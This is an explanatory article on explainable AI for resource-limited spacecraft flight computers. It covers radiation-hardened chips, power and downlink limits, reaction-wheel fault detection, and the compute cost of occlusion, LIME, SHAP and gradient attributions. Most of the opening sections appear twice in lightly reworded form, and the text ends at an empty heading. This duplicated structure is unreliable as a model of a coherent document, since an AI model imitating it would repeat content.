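# Explainable AI on resource-constrained flight computers

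## What is a flight computer, and what needs explaining on one?

A flight computer is the processor on a spacecraft or aircraft that runs the vehicle's software. It reads the sensors, keeps the vehicle pointing the right way, switches equipment on and off, stores data and communicates with the ground by radio. In many recent vehicles, the processor is connected to an accelerator chip, which does one kind of calculation very fast. The term "flight computer" includes that chip too.

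For most of the history of spaceflight, flight software consisted of rules that engineers wrote line by line. If a satellite switched off a heater, someone could find the line responsible. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from training on data instead, and a neural network with a hundred thousand learned numbers contains no such line. Explainable AI refers to methods that give people reasons for such a model's outputs. Researchers developed most of these methods on desktop machines and servers, with plenty of computing power and a person at the screen. A flight computer has little computing power to spare, and the person who wants the reason may be out of radio contact for hours.

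### The hardware

Four kinds of chip matter here. The examples below differ in nominal power by a factor of about a thousand and in nominal memory by a factor of several thousand.

| Kind | Example | Clock speed | Working memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation-hardened processor | RAD750 | up to 200 MHz | 256 MB on the Perseverance rover | about 5 W, or 10 W with its board |
| Microcontroller | MSP432P401R | up to 48 MHz | 64 kB | roughly 0.01 W |
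| FPGA | XQR5VFX130 | depends on the circuit, often 100–200 MHz | about 1.3 MB on the chip | depends on the circuit, often several watts |
| Commercial AI accelerator | Myriad 2 | 600 MHz | 2 MB on the chip, plus attached memory | about 1–2 W |

A radiation-hardened processor is usually an older design that a manufacturer has rebuilt to survive particle radiation. NASA's *Rover Components* lists two identical computers with such processors on the Mars rover Perseverance, one of them a spare, and a power source that supplied about 110 watts at launch. Each computer uses a RAD750 board, which takes nearly a tenth of that power. In *NASA High Performance Spaceflight Computing (HPSC) Overview*, Powell (2025) compares space processors and shows that the RAD750 has one core, designed in the mid-1990s, and no hardware for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks consist of.

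Microcontrollers are at the other end of the range. They put a processor and its memory on one cheap chip, like those in washing machines, and the smallest satellites use them as the main computer. A neural network can still fit on one. *Neural Network for Temperature Monitoring Deployed on a Low-power CubeSat Onboard Computer* describes a network that monitors a satellite's temperatures and takes 29.5 kB of memory on the chip in the table, measured on hardware on the ground. That is nearly half of the chip's memory, before adding any method for explaining the network's output.

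An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture by loading a new configuration. It holds thousands or millions of small look-up tables connected by programmable wiring. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions* (Antunes and Podobas, 2026) places it between ordinary processors, which are flexible but slow at running neural networks, and custom chips, which are the most efficient but are costly to make and can't be altered after launch. Perseverance uses the FPGA in the table to speed up vision tasks such as filtering and matching images, according to AMD, which makes the chip.

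Commercial AI accelerators come from the market for cameras and other small devices. Goodwill, Crum and colleagues explain in *NASA SpaceCube Edge TPU SmallSat Card for Autonomous Operations* that NASA engineers built a satellite card around one of these accelerators, Google's Edge TPU, because common spacecraft processors cannot come close to data-centre performance. The accelerators save energy partly through quantisation, which means storing a network and computing with it in low-precision numbers. They do little except run a trained network from input to output, which rules out some ways of explaining the network.

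### Why these machines lag behind those on the ground

Radiation is the oldest reason. A high-energy particle passing through a chip leaves behind charge that can turn a stored 0 into a 1. Over years, the accumulated dose also degrades the electronics. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) notes that particle errors can send a spacecraft into "safe mode", in which it shuts down nonessential operations until people on the ground fix the problem.

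This problem is worse on most FPGAs, because their memory also holds the circuit. A flipped bit there can change the circuit unnoticed, and the change persists until something rewrites the memory. Engineers respond with scrubbing (checking and rewriting the configuration at intervals) and with triplicate circuits that vote on the answer, both of which use capacity. Antunes and Podobas also describe tests by Gao and colleagues, who put a neural-network accelerator in a particle beam on the ground. Hits that corrupted the whole system fell mostly on the parts that move data and schedule instructions, while hits on the computing engine tended to lower the network's accuracy. A network that keeps running on slightly wrong arithmetic is hard to explain, because the chip may have caused an odd output rather than the equipment the network monitors.

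Energy is just as limited. A small satellite in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, typically has 10–50 watts for its computing payload, according to Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Satellite Intelligence*. Each orbit takes about 90 minutes, and for about 30 of them the Earth blocks the Sun and the satellite runs on batteries. Typically, 10–100 watt-hours of battery capacity are available for AI work. Running at 50 watts through one eclipse uses 25 watt-hours, which is more than the low end of that range. Repeatedly draining a battery deeply also wears it out.

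Heat also limits how much computing a flight computer can do. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a chip's heat has to travel through the board and the structure to an outer surface that radiates it. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from BUPT-1, a satellite in orbit, where temperature and available energy limited how much of the commercial processor's capacity was usable. The speed on an accelerator's data sheet is therefore a maximum, and explaining one output draws on the same limited capacity as computing the next.

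Nobody can replace the board after launch. Lin and colleagues estimate that satellite processors have up to five orders of magnitude less computing power than servers at the edge of ground networks, and the gap widens as the mission goes on. Software is easier to change, and the operators of BUPT-2 have updated applications in orbit. Many FPGAs can also receive a new circuit design by radio. A team could therefore upload a better explanation method years into a mission, if it fits within the memory and power the satellite launched with.

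Faster hardened chips are in development. NASA's High Performance Spaceflight Computing processor went into ground tests in February 2026. In May, JPL reported that it seemed to run at 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use, though it was still awaiting certification for flight. The speedup depends on the task. On an old benchmark of integer arithmetic, Powell gives the new processor a score of 28,130 and the RAD750 a score of 400, a factor of about 70. The gain should be much larger for neural networks, because the new processor has hardware for their matrix arithmetic.

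### The link to the ground

The downlink is the radio link from the vehicle to the ground. Some of the data it carries is telemetry, the vehicle's measurements of its own state, such as temperatures, currents and wheel speeds.

A satellite in low orbit can use a ground station only while it is above that station's horizon, a period called a contact window. Any one station gets a few windows a day, each lasting up to about ten minutes, according to Lin and colleagues. Four full windows would give 40 minutes of contact, less than 3 per cent of the day. Operators can rent time on more stations. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, so live conversation with a spacecraft there is impossible however good the antenna.

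During a communication window, a small satellite's radio typically transmits at 30–100 megabits per second. Ten minutes at the lower rate would move a little over 2 gigabytes, but little of that may be available for a fault report, because pictures fill it quickly and telemetry often has to use a different radio. *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (Thind, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Italian HEO satellites send payload data over one band and telemetry over another. The telemetry band is generally the slower of the two.

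An operator who receives an alarm and has a follow-up question may wait hours for the answer. Phillips (2026), in a thesis on a very small satellite called Delfi Twin, treats this delay as part of the design problem. The satellite should identify a suspected fault on board, summarise it compactly and send enough evidence for operators to make a first judgement. A short message of this kind is an evidence packet.

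Drones also have tight power and weight limits, because their batteries have to lift the aircraft as well as run the computer. But they fly low enough to use ordinary commercial chips without much worry about radiation, and the pilot usually has a continuous link, though terrain or jamming can break it. Drones have much less time to respond to a fault. A drone with a faulty motor may have a second or two, while a satellite with a faulty reaction wheel can often stay in safe mode for a day.

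### What the models decide

The best-established use of machine learning in orbit is choosing which images to send to the ground. In 2020 the European Space Agency (ESA) launched Φ-Sat-1, which ran a neural network on a Myriad 2 to recognise cloud so that the satellite need not transmit useless images. Φsat-2 followed with several applications on one satellite, FOREST-2 detected fires, and HYPSO-1 sorted pixels into sea, land and cloud. Even so, Thind and colleagues describe most AI flown so far as technology demonstration. Their own programme is meant to deliver maps of burnt land to Italian authorities, but in April 2026 the team was still integrating the onboard model.

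Fault detection has flown too. Li and colleagues list anomaly detection in telemetry among the experiments on OPS-SAT, an ESA satellite built for testing software. *Hera AI FDIR* (Malek, 2025) presents a detector for Hera, ESA's asteroid mission, written for the LEON3, another radiation-tolerant processor. That work uses telemetry from the spacecraft in flight, but this doesn't show that the detector has run on board.

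The American company Advanced Space reports that it tested SigmaZero on a small satellite near the Moon. SigmaZero applies machine learning to navigation data that a human expert would otherwise have to review in detail. The claim that it works well comes from the company itself.

A network can also steer a spacecraft. In *Autonomous Onboard Maneuver* (2025), computers on the ground calculate tens of thousands of course corrections for a spacecraft that has strayed from its path, and a network learns from them which correction suits a given position and velocity. Running the trained network takes very little computing, so it fits on existing flight hardware. The study tests it in simulation, on a transfer to the Moon.

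These uses call for different explanations. With an image filter, the concern is which images it discarded, because nobody will see them again. A steering network acts before anyone could read an explanation, so explanations are mainly useful for checking the network in advance and investigating its actions afterwards. A few satellites have begun to run language models, which can describe a decision in fluent sentences, but those sentences may have little to do with how the decision was made. The need for an explanation is clearest with a fault alarm, because a person has to act on it, and much of the research concerns this case.

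### A wheel that draws too much current

Spacecraft engineers call fault handling FDIR, for fault detection, isolation and recovery. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, isolation means locating the fault, and recovery means responding to it, for instance by switching to a spare unit. Most satellites rely on thresholds to detect faults. Each measurement has an upper and a lower limit, and crossing either one raises an alarm. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025) call this approach reliable but limited.

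A reaction wheel is a heavy disc on an electric motor inside a satellite. When the motor spins the disc faster one way, the satellite turns slowly the other way, which lets it point a camera without burning fuel. Hera has four reaction wheels, and the telemetry Malek uses gives each wheel's current, torque, speed and two temperatures every 16 seconds.

The current depends on what the motor has to do. If $J$ is the disc's inertia, $\dot\omega$ the rate at which its speed changes, $\tau_f$ the friction in the bearing and $k$ the torque the motor gives per ampere, then the current is

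$$i = \frac{J\,\dot\omega + \tau_f}{k}$$

A rise in measured current can therefore be harmless, as when a commanded turn increases $\dot\omega$. It can also mean that friction has grown, because the bearing is wearing or because the wheel is cold and its lubricant has thickened. The sensor may also be wrong, with no change in the actual current.

As an example with invented numbers, a wheel holding a steady speed might normally draw 0.20 amperes and have an alarm limit of 0.50. If the current crept up to 0.32 over a few days, it would not trigger the alarm. *An Interpretable Anomaly Detection and Identification Framework for Onboard ADCS Fault Management* (2026), a preprint on very small satellites, warns that abnormal currents within the limits can compromise the whole system that points the satellite.

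## What is a flight computer, and what needs explaining on one?

A flight computer is the processor that runs the software on a spacecraft or aircraft. It reads the sensors, keeps the vehicle pointing the right way, switches equipment on and off, stores data and communicates with the ground by radio. Many recent vehicles also have an accelerator chip, which is attached to the processor and does one kind of calculation very fast. The term "flight computer" includes that chip too.

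For most of the history of spaceflight, flight software consisted of rules that engineers wrote line by line. If a satellite switched off a heater, someone could find the line responsible. A machine-learning model instead learns its behaviour from data, and a neural network with a hundred thousand learned numbers contains no such line an engineer could point to. Explainable AI refers to methods that give people reasons for such a model's outputs. Most of these methods were developed on desktop computers and servers, with plenty of computing power and a person at the screen. A flight computer has little computing power to spare, and the person who wants the explanation may be out of radio contact for hours.

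### The hardware

Flight computers use four main kinds of chip. The examples below differ by a factor of about a thousand in power and several thousand in memory. The figures are nominal.

| Kind | Example | Clock speed | Working memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation-hardened processor | RAD750 | up to 200 MHz | 256 MB on the Perseverance rover | about 5 W, or 10 W with its board |
| Microcontroller | MSP432P401R | up to 48 MHz | 64 kB | roughly 0.01 W |
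| FPGA | XQR5VFX130 | depends on the circuit, often 100–200 MHz | about 1.3 MB on the chip | depends on the circuit, often several watts |
| Commercial AI accelerator | Myriad 2 | 600 MHz | 2 MB on the chip, plus attached memory | about 1–2 W |

A radiation-hardened processor is usually an older design that a manufacturer has rebuilt to survive particle radiation. NASA's *Rover Components* lists two identical computers with such processors on the Mars rover Perseverance, one of them a spare, and a power source that supplied about 110 watts to the whole rover at launch. A single board with the rover's processor, the RAD750, uses nearly a tenth of that power. Powell's (2025) comparison of space processors in *NASA High Performance Spaceflight Computing (HPSC) Overview* shows that the RAD750 has one core, designed in the mid-1990s, and no hardware for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks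 use.

Microcontrollers, at the other end, put a processor and its memory on one cheap chip, like those in washing machines. Some of the smallest satellites use one as the main computer. A neural network can still fit on one. *Neural Network for Temperature Monitoring Deployed on a Low-power CubeSat Onboard Computer* describes a network that monitors a satellite's temperatures and took 29.5 kB of memory in a ground test on the chip in the table. That is nearly half of the chip's memory, and explaining the network's output would take more.

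An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits engineers can change after manufacture by loading a new configuration. It holds thousands or millions of small look-up tables joined by programmable wiring. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions* (Antunes and Podobas, 2026) places it between the ordinary processor, which is flexible but often too slow for this work, and the custom chip, which is the most efficient but is costly to make and can't be altered after launch. According to AMD, which makes the FPGA in the table, Perseverance uses it to speed up vision tasks such as filtering and matching images.

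Commercial AI accelerators are made for cameras and other small devices. Goodwill, Crum and colleagues explain in *NASA SpaceCube Edge TPU SmallSat Card for Autonomous Operations* that NASA engineers designed a satellite card around one of them, Google's Edge TPU, because common spacecraft processors cannot match data-centre performance. These accelerators save energy partly through quantisation, which means storing and computing a network in low-precision numbers. They do little besides run a trained network from input to output, so some ways of explaining a network will not run on them.

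### Why these machines lag behind those on the ground

Radiation is the oldest reason. A high-energy particle passing through a chip leaves behind charge that can turn a stored 0 into a 1. Over years, the accumulated dose also degrades the electronics. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) notes that particle errors can send a spacecraft into "safe mode", in which it shuts down nonessential operations until people on the ground resolve the problem.

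This problem is worse on many FPGAs, because their memory also holds the circuit. A flipped bit there can silently change the circuit, and the change lasts until the memory is rewritten. Engineers counter this with scrubbing (checking and rewriting the configuration at intervals) and with triplicate circuits that vote on the answer, both of which use up capacity. Antunes and Podobas also describe tests by Gao and colleagues, who put a neural-network accelerator in a particle beam on the ground. The hits that corrupted the whole system were mostly on the parts that move data and schedule instructions, while those that only lowered the network's accuracy were mostly on the computing engine. A network that keeps running on slightly wrong arithmetic is hard to explain because an odd output may come from a fault in the chip rather than in the equipment the network monitors.

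Energy is equally limited. A small satellite in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, typically gives its computing payload 10–50 watts, according to *Satellite Intelligence* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each orbit takes about 90 minutes, and for about 30 of them the Earth blocks the Sun and everything runs on batteries. AI work typically gets 10–100 watt-hours of the battery capacity. Running at 50 watts through one eclipse uses 25 watt-hours, more than the smaller allocations in that range provide, and repeated charging and discharging wears the battery out.

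Heat also limits a flight computer. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a chip's heat has to travel through the board and the structure to an outer surface that radiates it. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from the orbiting satellite BUPT-1, where temperature and available energy limited how much of the computing capacity was usable. The speed on an accelerator's data sheet is therefore a maximum, and calculating an explanation for one output draws on the same limited capacity as producing the next.

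Engineers also can't replace the board after launch. According to Lin and colleagues, satellite processors have up to five orders of magnitude less computing power than servers at the edge of ground networks, and only the servers get hardware upgrades. Software is easier to change. Li and colleagues describe application updates to another satellite, BUPT-2, while it was in orbit, and operators can send new circuits to many FPGAs by radio. A team could therefore upload a better explanation method years into a mission, if it fits within the memory and power the satellite launched with.

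Faster hardened chips are on the way. NASA's High Performance Spaceflight Computing processor began tests at JPL in February 2026 and had not yet been certified for flight in May. That month, JPL reported that it seemed to run at 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use, but the gain depends on the task. On an old benchmark of integer arithmetic, Powell lists a score of 28,130 for the new processor and 400 for the RAD750, a factor of about 70. The gain should be much larger for neural networks, because the processor has hardware for their matrix arithmetic.

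### The link to the ground

The downlink is the radio link from the vehicle to the ground. Among other data, it carries telemetry, which is the vehicle's measurements of its own state, such as temperatures, currents and wheel speeds.

A satellite in low orbit can use a ground station only while it is above that station's horizon, a period called a contact window. According to Lin and colleagues, a satellite has a few windows a day with any one station, each lasting up to about ten minutes. Four full windows would give 40 minutes of contact a day, less than 3 per cent of the time. Operators can rent time on more stations to get more contact. For a spacecraft at Mars, a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel one way, so live conversation is impossible however good the antenna.

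During a contact window, a small satellite's radio typically sends 30–100 megabits per second. Ten minutes at the lower rate would move a little over 2 gigabytes. Pictures quickly fill that capacity, even though it seems large for a fault report, and telemetry may have to use a different radio. The Italian HEO satellites, for example, send payload data over one band and telemetry over another, according to *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (Thind, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026). The telemetry band is generally slower.

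An operator who receives an alarm and has a follow-up question may therefore wait hours for the answer. Phillips (2026), in a thesis on fault detection for very small satellites such as Delfi Twin, treats this delay as part of the design problem. The satellite should identify a suspected fault on board and send an evidence packet, a short message that summarises the fault and includes enough evidence for operators to make a first judgement.

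Drones share only some of these limits. Their batteries have to lift the aircraft as well as run the computer, so power and weight are limited. They fly low enough to use ordinary commercial chips without much worry about radiation, and the pilot usually has a continuous link, though terrain or jamming can break it. But drones have less time to respond to a failure. A satellite with a failing wheel can often stay in safe mode for a day, whereas a drone with a failing motor may have a second or two.

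### What the models decide

The most familiar use of machine learning in orbit is choosing which images to send to the ground. In 2020 the European Space Agency (ESA) launched Φ-Sat-1, which ran a neural network on a Myriad 2 chip to recognise cloud, so that it need not transmit useless images. Φsat-2 followed as a platform for several such applications, FOREST-2 detected fires, and HYPSO-1 sorted pixels into sea, land and cloud. Even so, Thind and colleagues describe most AI flown so far as technology demonstration. The HEO satellites carry a newer Myriad chip for a working service that maps burnt land for Italian authorities, but in April 2026 the team was still integrating the onboard model.

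Fault detection has also run in flight. Li and colleagues list anomaly detection in telemetry among the experiments on OPS-SAT, an ESA satellite for testing software. *Hera AI FDIR* (Malek, 2025) presents a detector for Hera, ESA's asteroid mission, written for the LEON3, another radiation-tolerant processor. Its telemetry comes from the spacecraft in flight, which is weaker evidence than running the detector on board would be.

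Advanced Space, an American company, reports that it tested SigmaZero on a small satellite near the Moon. SigmaZero applies machine learning to navigation data that human experts have traditionally had to review in detail. The claim that it works well comes from the company itself.

A network can also steer a spacecraft. *Autonomous Onboard Maneuver* (2025) describes a method in which computers on the ground calculate tens of thousands of course corrections for a spacecraft that has strayed from its path. A network learns from these examples to compute the right correction from the spacecraft's state. Running the trained network takes very little computing, so it fits on modern flight hardware. The study's goal was to simulate such corrections for a transfer to the Moon.

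These uses call for different explanations. With an image filter, the main concern is which images it discarded, because nobody will see them again. A steering network acts before anyone could read an explanation, so explanations are mainly useful for checking the network in advance and investigating its decisions afterwards. Language models, which satellites have only begun to run, can describe a decision in fluent sentences, but those sentences may have little to do with how the decision was made. The need for an explanation is clearest with a fault alarm, because a person has to know the reason for the alarm in order to act.

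### A wheel that draws too much current

Spacecraft engineers call fault handling FDIR, for fault detection, isolation and recovery. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, isolation means locating the fault, and recovery means responding to it, for instance by switching to a spare unit. Detection has traditionally relied on thresholds. Each measurement has an upper and a lower limit, and crossing either one raises an alarm. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025) call this approach reliable but limited.

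A reaction wheel, a heavy disc on an electric motor inside the satellite, shows the limits. When the motor spins the disc faster one way, the satellite turns slowly the other way, so it can point a camera without burning fuel. Hera has four of these wheels, and the telemetry Malek uses includes each wheel's current, torque, speed and two temperatures every 16 seconds.

The current depends on what the motor has to do. If $J$ is the disc's inertia, $\dot\omega$ the rate at which its speed changes, $\tau_f$ the friction in the bearing and $k$ the torque the motor gives per ampere, then the current is

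$$i = \frac{J\,\dot\omega + \tau_f}{k}$$

A rise in measured current can therefore be harmless, because a commanded turn has increased $\dot\omega$. It can also mean that friction has grown, either because the bearing is wearing or because the wheel is cold and its lubricant has thickened. Or the sensor may be wrong and the current unchanged.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a wheel holding a steady speed normally draws 0.20 amperes and the alarm limit is 0.50. If the current creeps up to 0.32 over three days, it triggers no alarm. *An Interpretable Anomaly Detection and Identification Framework for Onboard ADCS Fault Management* (2026), a preprint on very small satellites, addresses such cases, in which abnormal currents within the limits can compromise the whole system that points the satellite.

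A detector trained on the wheel's normal behavior can catch the change. It estimates the expected current from the speed, torque and temperature, then subtracts that estimate from the measured current. The difference, called the residual, is 0.12 amperes here, which is large for a wheel doing its usual work.

A bare alarm would read something like "wheel 3, anomaly, 04:12". The operator who finds it at the next contact cannot tell whether the cause is a commanded turn or a worn bearing. An explained alarm adds a few details: the current is 0.12 amperes above the expected value and has been climbing for three days, no turn is under way, the other wheels look normal, and this wheel is two degrees warmer than usual. These details rule out a turn. The warmth also counts against cold lubricant, and against a faulty current sensor, because a false reading would not heat the wheel. A worn bearing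 is now the most likely cause, and the operator can slow the wheel down and get the spare ready without waiting for another pass.

The source of the explanation depends on the detector. If the detector is a short rule, such as raising an alarm when the residual stays above 0.1 amperes for an hour while the spacecraft is not turning, the rule itself is the explanation. A model this simple is called interpretable. A neural network that takes in all four wheels at once may catch subtler faults, but nobody can read its working. A separate procedure then has to explain the output after the network has produced it, which is called a post hoc explanation. This is often an attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one output, for example 0.7 for the current, 0.2 for the temperature and 0.1 for the speed. The scores don't identify a physical cause, such as a bearing fault, so a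 person or another program has to work that out. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, work on explainable FDIR for attitude and orbit control, the subsystem that includes reaction wheels.

An explanation can lack fidelity or diagnostic accuracy, and the two problems are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the model computed. If the network ignored the temperature and the attribution gives temperature the top score, fidelity is poor. Diagnostic accuracy is whether the explanation names the true physical cause. For example, a network trained only on data from warm months may report a failing wheel in its first cold season, because the lubricant thickens and the current rises. An attribution that gives the current the top score describes the network's computation correctly but doesn't identify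 the cold as the cause, and an operator who retires the wheel because of it loses a healthy wheel.

Fidelity is also much easier to test. An engineer can take any data, change an input, rerun the network and check whether the output changes as the attribution implied. Testing diagnostic accuracy requires faults with known causes, and healthy spacecraft produce few of them. Malek lists the absence of real anomalies among the main difficulties with the first four months of Hera's wheel data, along with spikes caused by ordinary commands.

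## How much computation does an explanation cost?

The computation needed to produce an attribution's scores varies widely by method. A convenient unit is the forward pass, one run of the model from input to output. Some methods need almost no computation beyond the pass that raised the alarm. Others need a thousand more passes, and the exact form of one of the best-known methods can need more than any computer could finish.

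*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) divides attribution methods into four families. Perturbation methods alter the input and rerun the model, surrogate methods fit a simpler model around one input, gradient methods use the slope of the output, and decomposition methods split the output among the inputs. The methods most often proposed for small computers come from the first three families, and some combine two.

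### Rerunning the model on altered inputs

Occlusion is the simplest method. A program replaces one input with a neutral value, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the measured input and $x_{\setminus i}$ the same input with part $i$ replaced, the score is

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Hiding $M$ inputs one at a time takes $M$ extra passes through the model and hardly any memory. A detector that takes one reading of each of Hera's 20 wheel measurements would need 20 extra passes. A picture has too many pixels to hide one by one, so programs hide square patches instead.

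Occlusion can miss inputs that duplicate each other. If two thermometers sit on the same wheel and the program hides one at a time, the network still gets the temperature from the other. Both thermometers then score close to zero, even if the temperature caused the alarm.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides several inputs at a time. It makes $N$ altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts replaced, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a weighted linear formula to the results:

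$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{k=1}^{N} \pi_k\left(f(z_k) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, b_{ki}\right)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the $k$-th copy, $b_{ki}$ is 1 if that copy keeps input $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\pi_k$ is a weight that is larger for copies that resemble the original. The fitted numbers $w_1$ to $w_M$ are the explanation.

An explanation takes $N$ forward passes, and $N$ is often around a thousand because with few random copies the scores change noticeably from one run to the next. The fit is quick, but it needs a table of about $M \times M$ numbers. For 196 image patches, the table has about 38,000 numbers and takes up 154 kB at four bytes each, more than twice the memory of the MSP432 microcontroller. For 20 wheel measurements, it takes up less than 2 kB.

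### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In explainable AI, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its output. SHAP is a family of methods that compute or estimate these values.

Let $v(S)$ be the output when the inputs in the set $S$ keep their measured values and the rest take normal ones. The Shapley value of input $i$ is the change in output from adding $i$, averaged over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

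$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose a detector has only two inputs, current and temperature (the numbers here are invented). Its alarm score is 0.1 when both are normal, 0.6 when only the current is abnormal, 0.2 when only the temperature is abnormal, and 0.9 when both are. The abnormal current raises the score by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The abnormal temperature raises the score by 0.1 or 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.8, which is the rise in the alarm score from 0.1 to 0.9.

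That example needed four outputs, one for each subset of the inputs. In general, $M$ inputs have $2^M$ subsets. One wheel's five measurements have 32 subsets, which are easy to compute. Four wheels have 20 measurements and 1,048,576 subsets. The amount of computation also depends on how the program chooses "normal" values. If it averages over 100 examples of normal data instead of using one fixed baseline, every subset takes 100 passes through the model.

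Sampling avoids most of this computation. A program picks a random order, switches the inputs from their normal values to their measured values one at a time, and credits each input with the change it causes in the output. Each order takes roughly $M$ passes, so 50 orders of 20 inputs need about 950 passes. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times the computation. Another version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear formula as LIME does, but weights the samples so that the result approaches the Shapley values.

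TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees without listing every subset of inputs. A tree tests one input at a time, for instance whether the current exceeds 0.3 amperes, and follows branches to a final value called a leaf. Because each leaf depends only on the inputs tested on the way to it, TreeSHAP can calculate what share of the subsets would reach it. For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and a depth of $D$, the work grows as $T L D^2$. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5 would take on the order of 80,000 steps, however many inputs there are.

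The type of tree model still greatly affects how much computation an explanation takes. Tolay (2026) found this in *Beyond Detection Accuracy* using detectors of attacks on networks of small connected devices. Each detector used 39 inputs. A random forest averages many separately trained trees, while XGBoost adds trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

| Detector | Stored size | Prediction, one sample | TreeSHAP, one sample | TreeSHAP, 5,000 samples |
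|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.5 MB | 0.05 ms | 1.3 ms | 5.6 s |
| Random forest | 22.5 MB | 14 ms | 126 ms | 701 s |
| XGBoost | 0.9 MB | 0.27 ms | 3.3 ms | 1.5 s |

On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless samples, the random forest and XGBoost detected attacks almost equally well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.983 and 0.984. But explaining 5,000 samples took 476 times as long for the forest as for XGBoost. A team that chose its detector on accuracy alone could easily pick the one that takes far longer to explain. Tolay timed the explanations on an ordinary computer and ran the 5,000-sample explanations only once, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute times, and even the ratios could change on a flight processor.

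### Working backwards through the network

A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input. For a reaction wheel, it tells how much the alarm score would change if the current rose slightly. A program can estimate it with forward passes alone, by raising one input by a small amount $\epsilon$ and rerunning the model:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\epsilon,\dots,x_M) - f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

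*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) applies this method to an XGBoost model for detecting malicious circuits hidden in chips. With five inputs, the method took five extra model evaluations and 0.16 ms, compared with 1.10 ms for SHAP. However, a tree model's output changes in steps, so if raising an input by 0.01 doesn't cross one of the model's thresholds, the estimated slope is zero, even if the input was decisive.

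Backpropagation is a faster way to compute a neural network's gradients. After the forward pass, a backward pass carries the gradients from the output to the inputs, one layer at a time. Antunes and Podobas count the arithmetic operations in a fully connected layer as 2 × inputs × outputs. Carrying the gradients back through the same weights takes the same number of operations, so computing the gradient for all the inputs takes about as much arithmetic as one more forward pass, whether there are 20 inputs or 20,000.

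The backward pass needs more memory, however. In ordinary use, the chip can overwrite each layer's results, called activations, as soon as the next layer has used them. To compute a gradient, it must keep information about them for the backward pass. A network with ten layers of 20 kB each (invented figures) might run in 40 kB but need 200 kB for a gradient if it stores every activation in full. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 or 0 depending on its input, so for ReLU alone, one bit per activation is enough. Smoother functions, and the multiplications inside recurrent networks, need the actual values.

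Flight accelerators are mostly built to run a network's forward pass. Capuano's University of Naples thesis, *Edge AI for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2025), describes how engineers prepare a network for CoreVectorBlox, an accelerator design for PolarFire FPGAs. The software removes layers that matter only in training, converts the rest to 8-bit integers, and compiles them into a list of instructions, one for each layer. The accelerator cannot compute in floating point. Google's Edge TPU also uses only 8-bit integers, and its software sends unsupported operations to the main processor. Engineers could run a backward pass there too, but without the accelerator's speed.

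Low precision makes gradients harder to compute. An 8-bit number has only 256 levels, so small gradients can round to zero. A quantised network's output also changes in steps, like a decision tree's, so engineers usually take the gradient of the original high-precision network, which may behave differently from the one on board. In *On-Board Anomaly Detection on a Flight-Ready System*, Koch, Krstova and colleagues report that quantisation reduced a telemetry detector's accuracy from 82.5 to 58.9 per cent. Training that allowed for the rounding raised it to only 66.1 per cent.

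Small graphics processors (GPUs) are more flexible. Capuano also tested a Jetson Orin Nano, a commercial module whose general-purpose cores support the software researchers use to train networks, so it can run a backward pass. It drew 10.5 watts in floating point, a large share of the power a small satellite has for computing.

Gradient-based explanations can be quick on a GPU. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), which concerns mobile-phone networks, reports that a forward pass took 5 ms and an explanation built from five gradient steps added 2.8 ms. SHAP with only 16 samples would have added an estimated 15 ms. Sixteen passes would take 80 ms if run one after another, so the GPU would presumably process many of them in parallel. An accelerator that takes one input at a time cannot do this.

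Plain gradients also fail when the output has levelled off. If an alarm score has already reached 0.99, a little more current hardly changes it. The gradient is then close to zero for the very input that caused the alarm. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a normal input $x'$ to the measured input $x$. *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the formula as

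$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Fifty points take roughly as much computation as 100 forward passes. Memory use stays the same as for one gradient, because the program can process the points one at a time and keep a running total. The scores should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the program can check the sum and add more points if it is off.

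### Heatmaps from the last layers

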